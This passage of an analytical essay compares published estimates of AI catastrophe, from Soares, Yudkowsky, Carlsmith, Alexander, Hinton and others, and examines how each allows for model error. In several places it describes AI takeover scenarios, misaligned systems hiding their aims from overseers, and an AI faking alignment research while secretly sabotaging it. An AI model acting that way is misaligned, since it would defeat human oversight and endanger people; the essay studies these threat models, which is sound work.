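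In this illustration, the final estimate depends almost entirely on how likely humanity is to be competent. The table varies only that probability and keeps the three requirements and the values 0.9 and 0.1 fixed.

| Chance that humanity is competent about AGI | Survival | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 64% |
| 25% | 18% | 82% |
| 10% | 7% | 93% |
| 5% | 4% | 96% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

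To stay above 90 percent, Soares would have to give competence a chance below about 14 percent. His evidence is mostly the United States government's response to COVID. In his account, the government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought and told citizens not to use any. Soares calls it wishful thinking to expect an early AI accident to prompt governments to act, since the pandemic was a warning of the same kind and the response was poor. He also recalls expecting after the 2012 American election that public discontent would push politics in a sensible direction, and he was right about the discontent but very wrong about the direction.

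Sempere found this unconvincing. In the discussion of his own essay, he said the post mostly reports what Soares believes has to happen, so a reader can only judge each item by how plausible it feels. He also questioned the comparison with COVID, because he thought the defence department would probably handle a threat from AGI and considered it much more competent than the agencies that handled the pandemic. One badly managed crisis is limited evidence for a probability below 14 percent, particularly as governments have managed other dangers better. Soares makes a stronger point when he observes that technical people tend to assume competent people are handling policy, while policy people assume the same about the technical work.

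Soares assigns the remaining probability to three possibilities, without giving a number for each. He may be wrong about humanity's competence, his whole model may be "way off-base for some reason", or humanity may succeed against the odds, to which he gives only a "teeny chance". Suppose his estimate is 92 percent and he divides the other 8 points into 4 for unexpected competence, 3 for a mistaken model and 1 for luck. Humanity could die even if the model is wrong, so he would be less than 97 percent sure of it. If humanity survives in half the cases where the model is wrong, the 3 points imply a 6 percent chance of a mistaken model. Someone could reasonably call 6 percent too low, but Soares has plainly allowed for error.

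### The premise that the AI would win

The list of requirements covers how people might fail to align an AGI, but not what would happen next. In a comment on the post, titotal objected that Soares treats the victory of an early rogue AI as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. An AI could also do things that nobody wants without killing everyone, so a failure of alignment would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

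A shared premise limits the disjunctive argument. Every route to ruin on Soares's list requires a misaligned system to overpower humanity, so the routes' combined probability can't exceed the probability of that happening.

Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, supplied the missing argument. He thinks human intelligence is a low bar for AI to pass, because evolution never selected people for science, which they can do only as a side effect of other abilities, and because most people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. His example is the board game Go, where about a year passed between an AI's first win against a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed what people had learned in some 2,500 years of study after roughly 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger calls Go a strong hint, not proof, since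 physical science depends on data from the world and a board game doesn't. He also suspects that the world already has more than enough computing power to run AGI.

His claim is also weaker than the one titotal criticized, because it requires only that at least one early AGI could win. If each misaligned system had an even chance of defeating humanity, humanity would have about a 3 percent chance of surviving five independent attempts. But the attempts would not be independent, because after one failed takeover people would know what they were facing and might shut down the remaining systems. They might also do very little, as Soares expects. Another commenter objected that the model leaves out a large effort after a warning, slower progress, and a later arrival of AGI. The high estimate therefore depends on low expectations of human institutions at this step too.

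### Yudkowsky on the direction of errors

Yudkowsky also allows for mistakes in his model. In an online discussion hosted by MIRI in September 2021, he told mostly anonymous participants that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He placed what hope he had in a "positive model violation", or miracle, in which part of his model turns out to be wrong in humanity's favour. He wanted to prepare by setting up teams of trusted researchers who would not publish their results, because he thought people would need such teams to take advantage of a miracle.

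Human competence matters less to Yudkowsky than to Soares. When a participant asked whether his outlook was so grim for technical or social reasons, he said the difficulties were technical. He thought that even if a handful of projects cooperated perfectly, others would build AGI within three months to two years, too soon for anyone to align a system powerful enough to stop them. In the example above, suppose that a competent humanity has only a 5 percent chance of meeting the technical requirement. Even with a 25 percent chance of competence, the chance of survival falls to about 1 percent (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). Yudkowsky can therefore reach an estimate of about 99 percent without assuming that people will behave foolishly.

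In *We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky said that he must be wrong about something, and compared the situation to building a rocket for the first time. An engineer who has made a mistake should expect the rocket to fail, and it would be surprising if the mistake made it fly twice as high on half the fuel. An error in his reasoning about AI would likewise be unlikely to make alignment easier. A comment in *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A* makes the similar but more general point that an engineering problem doesn't get solved because it turned out to be weirder than expected, since almost all courses of action still miss the goal.

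The rocket comparison has drawn good objections, many of them in the discussion of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply from an alignment researcher who puts doom at around 5 percent. A builder's mistakes usually do make a rocket worse, but Yudkowsky is predicting that other people's rocket will fail, and such a critic can easily notice a problem while missing its solution. Before anyone had made good heat-resistant tiles, a careful critic could have concluded that re-entry would destroy any spacecraft, and would have been too pessimistic. One commenter thought alignment might already have a comparable solution in training methods that build in human preferences from an early stage.

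A defender answered that even if the critic is wrong about a particular fault, the rocket may still crash for another reason. This is true of rockets because almost everything in them has to work. Whether it is true of AI depends on how narrow the target is, which is the point in dispute, so the comparison illustrates Yudkowsky's view more than it supports it.

Yudkowsky's estimate of above 99 percent also requires a very high fallback probability. He can allow for a fair amount of error and keep that estimate only if nearly all his possible errors would leave humanity just as badly off.

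In the 2021 discussion Yudkowsky gave an example that fits his theory. He had once argued that very rapid progress would require an AI that rewrote and improved itself. He was unpleasantly surprised that such simple systems began to generalize, and that they improved so fast with more computing power. He inferred that AI might spend some time at an interesting level below superintelligence, but he was not sure this helped. His model had been wrong, but his overall conclusion stayed the same. However, he was judging the importance of his own mistake, and someone with a lower estimate would probably have counted the extra time in humanity's favour.

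Yudkowsky has a more specific reason to expect trouble from unknown errors. Developers train an AI while it is too weak to deceive them, then depend on the training to hold once it is stronger. If the training fails in a dangerous system, they cannot correct the system afterwards, because its first serious error may kill them. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist in the same discussion, agreed with most of Yudkowsky's points but was much more optimistic. He wanted to run only software that comes with a mathematical proof of safe behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that people can prove facts about the arithmetic inside a neural network, but not about what the network is trying to do in the outside world. Omohundro expected today's networks to give way to designs that people can reason about, so he was disputing a premise rather than appealing to general fallibility.

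### Is catastrophe overdetermined?

A contributor to the forum LessWrong estimated the chance of AI catastrophe at about 98 percent if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. The contributor argued that the outcome is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce it, so removing one would not prevent it. The contributor was less confident that superintelligence would arrive within five years.

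The case is a series of fallback positions. Aligning a superintelligence looks much harder than landing people on the Moon. If that is wrong, alignment is still hard in practice. If it is fairly easy, the proposed plans make little sense. If the plans are sound, the AI companies lack NASA's competence. If some of them have it, the most reckless company won't. Even if they all do, they are spending most of their effort making AI more capable.

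An estimate of 98 percent doesn't require great confidence in any of these six claims. If each had an even chance of being enough to cause catastrophe, and all were independent, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. But they are clearly not independent, since at least three concern the conduct of AI companies and the others all concern how difficult alignment is. If the six amount to two independent claims, each with an even chance of being enough to cause catastrophe, the chance of survival rises to 25 percent.

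The contributor seems aware of this. They are more than 90 percent confident in nearly all the main claims of the post's series. If six independent barriers each had a 90 percent chance of stopping humanity from avoiding catastrophe, its chance of avoiding it would be one in a million. The stated estimate of 98 percent leaves a 2 percent chance, which is 20,000 times as high. The post also admits that some of its claims may be wrong. A reader asked for more predictions that other people could check, to show that such confidence is justified. The request is fair, because readers can't tell from someone's reasons alone how often that person is right.

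*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a way around several of the barriers. Developers would first build AI systems trustworthy enough to replace the most reliable human researchers. Those systems would align a slightly more capable successor, which would align the next, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. AI might also be better than people at interpreting another AI's thoughts.

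The success of this plan depends on how reliable each handover is. If each has a 99 percent chance of preserving alignment, a chain of twenty succeeds 82 percent of the time, but at 95 percent it succeeds only 36 percent of the time. The odds would be better if later systems could detect and repair earlier mistakes, and worse if a misaligned system could hide its aims from the people checking it. The LessWrong contributor rejects the plan's starting point, arguing that no AI will be smart enough to solve alignment while still too weak to rebel. Listing more barriers would not settle whether such an AI is possible.

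### Long arguments with loose concepts

Sempere, responding to estimates such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070, worried mainly about the quality of the concepts behind them. In his view, long chains of reasoning are unreliable when their terms are imprecise, even if each step looks valid. He gives the example of the argument that a tax on land value distorts no decisions, because the amount of land is fixed and its value doesn't depend on what the owner does. Many people find this persuasive, but applying the tax requires measuring the value of the land separately from the buildings, which can introduce inefficiencies that aren't apparent from the theoretical concept of land value.

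He distrusts the concepts behind the classical argument for similar reasons. People developed much of it in the 2000s with idealized reasoning machines in mind, and he is unsure which of the old concerns, such as alien values or a desire for world domination, apply to systems trained by deep learning. He accepts that an arbitrarily capable AI would be very dangerous, but little follows from this about when the danger starts or whether weaker, less harmful versions would come first. He put the chance that advanced power-seeking AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 at around 40 percent, and the chance of doom at around 10 percent. If doom requires such AI by that date, his conditional estimate is about 25 percent, which is moderate but well above the 10 percent he would usually be quoted for.

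Bensinger answered that the move to deep learning makes him more worried, because it produces systems that nobody understands and gives developers few ways to control them. He accepted that roughly human-level AI might exist for some years before anything stronger, but he would lower his estimate only if he saw a likely path from those years to a world in which nobody builds the dangerous kind. Without such a path, the delay would only be a reason to expect catastrophe later. He did agree with Sempere that a claim about "our lifetimes" calls for more caution, because the case for extremely high risk seemed strong to him but he was much less certain about the timing.

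Sempere also pointed to a bias in which arguments get developed. A small, able community has spent years producing reasons to worry, while people who find the idea silly soon leave without working out their objections. He and his fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders can answer every common objection whether or not their view is true. Bensinger thought the effect was modest in a field this old. Even if ten times as much effort goes into reasons for worry as into objections, the thousandth argument adds less than the tenth, and anyone can read the existing ones. His reply addresses the concern that a decisive objection remains undiscovered, but it does less to show that people are weighing the known arguments fairly.

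*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* examines the same weakness point by point in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect catastrophe. The reviewer still agrees with most of the items but finds that much of the argument depends on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution" (very unlike the situations an AI met in training). Yudkowsky argues, for instance, that safety training on a weak system won't carry over to one strong enough to take over the world. The reviewer replies that developers only need methods that carry over from each model to the slightly better one after it, and that the list gives no way to tell at what level of ability this would stop working. The reviewer would accept such vagueness in a claim that AI may be dangerous, but not in an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain.

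Several commenters defended Yudkowsky. One compared gradual improvements in safety to protecting a house from a thief who keeps getting smarter, where a wall or a decoy chest of fake gold only gains some time. Another pointed out that Anthropic's checks for misalignment depend substantially on its models being unable to hide it, and that this assumption weakens with each generation. These are good reasons to doubt that step-by-step progress will stay safe, but neither commenter identifies the capability level at which it fails. Without that, a person who accepts nearly the whole list could reasonably put the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent or at 95.

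### Reviewers of the 2025 book

Much of the criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was also about its confidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the AI industry, wrote in The Times Literary Supplement that the situation is worrying, but much less so than the book suggests. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that its authors had failed to make an evidence-based scientific case. Clara Collier complained in Asterisk Magazine that the book left premises unexplained and that its authors seemed unable to revise old beliefs. Steven Levy of Wired had a gut feeling that the book's scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but said he couldn't be sure they were wrong.

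Levy is purely discounting. He identifies no false step in the argument but hesitates to accept its conclusion because it is so strange. Becker and Collier raise an objection that Yudkowsky and Soares could in principle answer with evidence or a fuller argument.

Estimates above 90 percent rest partly on the claim that people can sometimes predict an ending without predicting the path to it. For example, a person who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, will lose, although nobody can say which moves will beat them. According to *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about his record on near-term AI, saying that knowing where a rocket will land doesn't require knowing its trajectory. The reviewer finds this unconvincing because some of the people who disagree with Yudkowsky, especially Christiano, did foresee much of the trajectory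 and cited those predictions when they argued with him. One commenter replied that the difference in accuracy between the two men isn't huge, while another said that deferring to Yudkowsky's writing would have led them to bad predictions.

The chess comparison answers the objection that Yudkowsky and Soares can't describe how AI would kill everyone, but it doesn't show how sure anyone should be of the premises of the classical argument. Stockfish has a record of winning, and the rules of chess guarantee that its goal conflicts with its opponent's. With superintelligence, people have to infer both the conflict and the imbalance in ability from that argument.

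Their other answer is that the exact number matters little. They write on If Anyone Builds It that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI. They may be right, in which case their policy doesn't depend on their confidence, but this isn't evidence that the higher estimate is accurate.

### Which estimates fit the charge

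Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent rests on his argument that controlling a superintelligence indefinitely is impossible, which he has compared to building a perpetual motion machine. Over a long enough period, even a small annual risk of losing control adds up to near-certainty. At 1 percent a year, though, reaching 99.99 percent takes more than 900 years, and reaching it within a century would require an annual risk of almost 9 percent. Axios gave no period for his estimate. If the argument is an impossibility claim, the estimate also requires near-certainty that the claim is correct. If humanity would have an even chance of survival were the claim wrong, the probability that it is wrong can be at most 1 in 5,000. Yudkowsky and Soares called 99.999 percent insane, and Yampolskiy's estimate implies a chance of survival only ten times as high as that figure does.

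Soares states the strongest objection to his own calculation, accepts it, and lists the possible failure of his whole model as one remaining source of hope, so he cannot fairly be accused of ignoring model error. The weak points in his estimate are his low opinion of human institutions and his unstated premise that a rogue AI would win, both of which a critic can dispute directly. The LessWrong estimate of 98 percent also comes with an admission of possible error, but it depends heavily on treating related barriers as independent.

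Yudkowsky is harder to classify because he says outright that he must be wrong about something, rather than treating his argument as flawless. But his 99.5 percent estimate leaves only half a percentage point for all favourable surprises combined, including any from mistakes he hasn't thought of. His only support for so small an allowance is the claim that errors almost never make things better, which the rocket comparison does not establish.

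## Moderate estimates built by multiplying premises

Bengio's calculation from four probabilities uses a common method for reaching a moderate estimate. The estimator splits the route to catastrophe into steps, judges how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Carlsmith put the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised this to over 10 percent.

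His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he judges each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

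1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
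6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy invited about a dozen people to review the draft. They included the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, and Soares, who gave his numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Carlsmith reported their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

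| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Tarsney | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 85% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 50% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 95% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 80% | 98% | 40% |
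| Product | 5% | 69% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |

The highest product is about three million times the lowest. Thorstad's tiny figure comes almost entirely from premises 3 and 5. He rejected parts of the argument, because he wanted a better case that capable systems tend to seek power and doubted that humanity could lose power permanently. The superforecasters don't look generally cautious either, since they gave higher figures than Carlsmith for the first three premises. Their product is lower than his because they think people would contain the damage, and because fewer of them regard a permanent loss of power as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers the last question largely a matter of ethics and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

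### Where Soares and Carlsmith disagree

Soares thought Carlsmith had framed the problem well but that 5 percent was much too low. Soares's product is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and most of the difference comes from premises 3 and 5. Replacing only Carlsmith's 40 percent figures for those two premises with Soares's 90 and 95 percent would raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5 to 27 percent.

On premise 3, Soares thinks alignment only has to be too hard to finish between the day one team builds a sufficiently capable AGI and the day someone deploys one unsafely. He doesn't assume that it is extraordinarily difficult. In replies that appear alongside the review, Carlsmith says he expects years of work with systems advanced enough to provide real evidence about the problem. He also gives some weight to the possibility that AI systems will simply do what people train them to do.

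Their disagreement about premise 5 is mostly about warnings. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a survivable disaster is unlikely to come first. If one did, he expects society would fail to act on the warning. He predicted that even after COVID, governments would not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but noted the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought an AI was unlikely to fail in a way that did that much harm without doing more.

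The 2070 deadline explains little of the gap. Dividing each person's product by his figure for premise 1 gives the chance of catastrophe if APS systems become feasible by then, which is 8 percent for Carlsmith and 81 percent for Soares. Soares's estimate is still 10 times Carlsmith's, down from 13 times. Some of the remaining gap may come from definitions, because Soares used his own category, systems able to do the long and deep reasoning that the most dangerous technologies require. He acknowledged that this might have moved some of the disagreement from one premise to another.

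Carlsmith tried to allow for two sources of error in his premise figures, but doesn't say how much this changed them. He has a general sense that detailed visions of the future like this one are usually wrong, often in ways nobody discussed, and he notes that most of his friends and colleagues already worry about AI. When he explained to Soares why their numbers differ, he listed eight things about which he was more hopeful or less certain. Only one was the possibility that the whole discussion is confused in some crucial way. The other seven concern the world, such as how fast AI will improve and how competently society will respond.

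General doubt is therefore unlikely to account for most of the gap. Even if it had halved Carlsmith's estimate, removing it would only raise the estimate to about 10 percent, and Soares's figure would still be nearly seven times as high. If general doubt explained the whole gap, Carlsmith would have to agree with Soares about every premise and then give the argument about a 93 percent chance of being unsound, assuming no risk if it is unsound. He clearly doesn't think that. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about AI and human institutions.

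### Small doubts at every step

If six independent premises are each 99 percent likely, the probability that all of them are true is 94 percent. At 95 percent each, it is 74 percent, and at 85 percent each, it is 38 percent. Someone who thinks each premise is 95 percent likely, but subtracts ten points from each to be safe, roughly halves the final estimate without rejecting any premise.

The same subtraction also lowers Soares's own total. Taking ten percentage points off each of his six premises reduces it from 69 to 35 percent, and taking off twenty reduces it to 16 percent. A scientist could therefore start from Soares's probabilities, lower each out of what feels like ordinary caution, and arrive at the estimate of 10 to 20 percent that many concerned researchers give. None of the six adjusted figures would be below 65 percent, so this person would still consider every premise more likely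 than not.

Making the same reduction, from 69 to 16 percent, with a single discount at the end would require a 76 percent chance that the argument is unsound, even if there were no risk in that case. Few people who say they broadly accept the argument would openly state that much doubt, but they may not notice it when it is spread over six steps.

Carlsmith warns readers about this instability. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood and what he had been thinking about. Modest changes to the premises could also account for his later doubling of the figure. Raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, an increase of 6 to 12 points each, gives slightly more than 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but he did tell Soares that he was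 thinking of raising premise 5, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from rogue AI is more likely to be one in which people lose control completely.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate came mostly from dividing catastrophe into so many steps, an error Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. A person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will put most steps near 50 percent. Six such steps give about 1.5 percent and three give 12.5 percent, whatever the subject is, and Soares noticed that Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

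One way to commit the fallacy is to judge later steps without really assuming that the earlier ones came true. Soares's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about an even chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall. But a candidate who has survived several stages is probably better at campaigning than people thought.

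Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that Trump was an exceptional campaigner who would pass each stage with probability 0.95, and that otherwise he would pass each with probability 0.45. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50 percent, as in Silver's forecast. If he passes five stages, the chance that he is exceptional rises to 82 percent, and his chance of passing the sixth is 86 percent. Before the first stage, his chance of winning the nomination is about 8 percent, five times what multiplying six 50 percent chances would give.

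The equivalent for AI would be a cause that makes several of Carlsmith's premises true together. Carlsmith agreed with this point and suggested three candidates: very rapid progress in AI, general human incompetence, and Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he thought the point had a limit, because how hard alignment is depends on facts about the technology that have little to do with when AGI arrives or how well governments respond.

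People can also commit the fallacy because they are reluctant to give very high probabilities. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* observed that anyone can add trivial conditions to a forecast, such as that the laws of physics don't destroy the universe first. If forecasters, out of modesty, won't go above 99 percent for any of them, ten such conditions have a combined probability of only about 90 percent, although they add no real doubt.

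Multiplying premises also leaves out routes to catastrophe that don't satisfy every premise. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith accepts that this makes his 5 percent estimate a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two. He told Soares that such routes account for nowhere near half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. Even if they did account for half, the total would be about 10 percent, so correcting this omission alone can't close much of the gap.

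Carlsmith's main reply is that some events do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to estimate the probability of each part and multiply them. Squeezing an argument into one or two steps can hide how much it assumes. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: AGI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die. The task is to divide the argument where it naturally divides and to make any shared cause a separate premise.

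To check his answer, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product is again about 5 percent, whereas putting every premise near 50 percent would have given about 12.5 percent. This is only slight evidence against Soares's suspicion, because Carlsmith already knew his earlier result, and he says himself that the exercise doesn't do much to remove such biases.

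Two comparisons show roughly how large the bias is. Soares got 77 percent from the three-premise version and 69 percent from the six-premise one, and he took the difference as a sign that he had failed to correct for the fallacy. The superforecasters' median for all six premises being true was 1 percent, about five times the 0.2 percent that comes from multiplying their medians for each premise. Part of this second difference is statistical, since the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians. Even if Carlsmith's estimate needed a fivefold correction, it would rise to about 26 percent, well below Soares's 69. The fallacy could easily turn a moderate estimate into a low one, but it can't alone explain why Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates are so far apart.

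Soares's remedy is to list what survival requires as well. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare (50 percent), an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy (75 percent), and a research culture that takes it seriously and competently (60 percent). Multiplying these gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival, so moderate-looking figures can also favour catastrophe. Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that humanity could survive without meeting all three conditions. If it has a 20 percent chance of surviving when at least one is unmet, its overall chance rises to 38 percent. Either outcome will look improbable if an estimator describes it as a list of requirements, and only an argument about the requirements themselves can show that the list is right.

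### Counting one doubt six times

A doubt about a whole argument should be counted once, not again for each premise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a basic concept behind the classical argument is mistaken, such as the picture of an advanced AI as an agent with stable goals. If it is mistaken, all six premises may fail together, so this doubt should lower the final estimate by a tenth at most. If the person instead multiplies the probability of each premise by 0.9, the estimate falls by 47 percent.

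The error gets worse if the person also discounts the final product because long arguments often fail. If six premises each look 95 percent likely, their product is 74 percent. Discounting only that product, with an 80 percent chance that the argument is sound and a fallback probability of 5 percent if it is not, gives 60 percent. Taking ten points off each premise first and then applying the same discount gives 31 percent, about half as much, because the person has allowed for the same worry twice.

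A reader who lowers Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate because the argument is long and speculative risks counting that doubt twice, since his figures already include it. Carlsmith also wrote in his article on the superforecasters that he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. A reader who averages his estimate with theirs may therefore be adjusting for their views a second time.

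To avoid counting a doubt twice, an estimator can ask why they put each premise below 95 percent. If the reason is specific to the premise, such as a belief that governments react strongly to disasters, it should lower that premise's probability. Doubts that would apply equally to any long argument about the future should go into a single adjustment at the end. Soares adds that this general doubt should shrink with each successive premise. If the first three premises came true in the order Carlsmith listed them, his model would have passed a demanding test and would deserve more trust about the fourth.

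### Distributions and survival stories

An estimator who is unsure of a premise can give it a range of values instead of a single number. Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, did this with Carlsmith's model in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry for an essay contest on AI risk. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from an AI that people can't control is 1.6 percent. He considers it more important that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

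Multiplying ranges tends to produce many low results and a few very high ones. Suppose each of three premises is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent. In one case out of eight, all three are at 90 percent and the risk is 73 percent. In the other seven, the risk is 8.1 percent or less. The average is 12.5 percent, the same result as giving each premise 50 percent and multiplying.

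Replacing single numbers with ranges therefore doesn't reduce the overall probability if the premises are independent and the averages stay the same. It does show that most of the danger lies in a minority of possible worlds. Bates's best estimate is low partly because he averages the odds geometrically, by multiplying them and taking a root. In the example, this method gives about 3 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

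One commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* asked what a geometric average over possible worlds would mean. Another thought the method was a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, but acknowledged exceptions and mentioned that Ord had objected to it. In the three-premise example, a person who doesn't know which of the eight worlds they live in faces a 12.5 percent chance of catastrophe, because that is the average across all eight. The geometric average may be a sensible way to pool different people's opinions, but it doesn't give this person's chance of catastrophe. Bates's model also keeps the structure of Carlsmith's argument fixed, so it can't allow for routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

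*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, starts from four ways humanity might escape catastrophe. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful AI arrives, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may manage to detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failing. This resembles the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up.

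If each of the four stories has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is about 6 percent. If each chance is 90 percent, the result is 66 percent. An estimate of 95 percent requires each chance to be almost 99 percent, which seems to count heavily against very high estimates. But the first two stories are about whether powerful AI arrives at all. Only the last two apply when estimating the risk if someone builds superintelligence, and 50 percent chances then give 25 percent. The failures may also share a cause, since a company too careless to align its AI will probably be careless about monitoring it too.

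Grossi (2025) criticizes models of this type in *What are the odds?*, arguing that a person with no reason to favour either answer at each layer should arrive at a higher probability of doom than the simple calculation suggests, because the layers are related. The way an estimator divides the problem also makes a large difference. Someone equally ignorant about everything could ask only whether extremely powerful AI will arrive and whether it would then destroy humanity. Putting 50 percent on each question gives 25 percent, four times the result from the four stories. A moderate or low figure that comes from putting 50 percent on every layer therefore depends more on the number of layers than on anything about AI.

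### Scott Alexander's 20 percent

Scott Alexander, who wrote the 2010 essay on confidence inside and outside an argument, puts his p(doom) at 20 percent in *My AI Opinions* (2026). His detailed explanation rests on estimates about AI development rather than on doubt about his own reasoning. He defines a point of no return, after which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would give a 50 percent chance that the first AIs to cross this point want to eliminate humanity. Given the effort companies actually make, he lowers this to 20 percent.

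Alexander's main reason for the lower figure is the same hope as in the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that AI systems will do the alignment research in time. He thinks systems no better than the best human researchers might be enough, because developers could run millions of copies for the equivalent of centuries. He also finds present language models surprisingly friendly. He thinks research on training suggests that human ideas of good and evil are connected inside these models, so pushing a model towards part of what people consider good may also move it towards the rest.

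He considers two ways the plan could fail. AI companies are unlikely to train their systems well on the philosophical questions that alignment involves, and a misaligned AI might deliberately do the research badly. On the second, he argues that such an AI would want its successor to share its own goals, so it would have to do good alignment research in secret while giving people a convincing fake. Developers might catch it by inspecting its internal workings or by playing several AIs off against one another. Soares would reject much of this, but the disagreement is about what AIs will be able to do and when.

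Alexander allows for his own error mostly in his forecast of when AGI will arrive. He gives a 25 percent chance that it comes after 2045, and attributes the very late dates partly to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly to respect for smart people who expect slow progress. These doubts don't lower his 20 percent estimate, which is about what the first AIs past the point of no return will want, however late they arrive.

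On alignment, he admits that he may be optimistic because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws. He considered deferring to others, but found most alignment specialists on one side and ordinary AI experts, the public and common sense on the other. He gives the two sides about equal weight, so he makes no adjustment.

Alexander's 20 percent estimate is less exact than the reasoning behind it. He thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. If a pause removed all the danger, his estimate should fall from 20 percent to 12. He keeps it at 20 because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, and because a pause would mostly postpone the danger. He also concedes that he may be attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low.

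Alexander's 20 percent is only the chance of extinction. If the first such AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30 percent chance that humanity permanently loses most of its potential in some other way, for example under a regime with abhorrent values. Together these come to 44 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). His 20 and 44 percent are very close to Christiano's 20 and 46 percent. If p(doom) includes outcomes as bad as extinction, Alexander's estimate is more than twice the number people quote for him. He bases it almost entirely on his beliefs about AI and the people building it, and discounts it very little for the chance that his reasoning is wrong.

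## Moderate estimates reached by weighing other people's opinions

Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest case of someone who reports a moderate p(doom) because of what other people think. While taking questions in June 2024 at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, he said he thinks the existential risk is more than 50 percent but doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. After taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know", he put the risk at 10 to 20 percent.

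His only stated reason for the lower figure was that other people disagree with him. He didn't identify a faulty premise or appeal to the general unreliability of long arguments.

### The weight Hinton gives his own view

Suppose Hinton's own figure is 50 percent, the people he knows average 5 percent, and he reports 15 percent. If w is the share of the weight he gives himself, then

0.5 × w + 0.05 × (1 − w) = 0.15,

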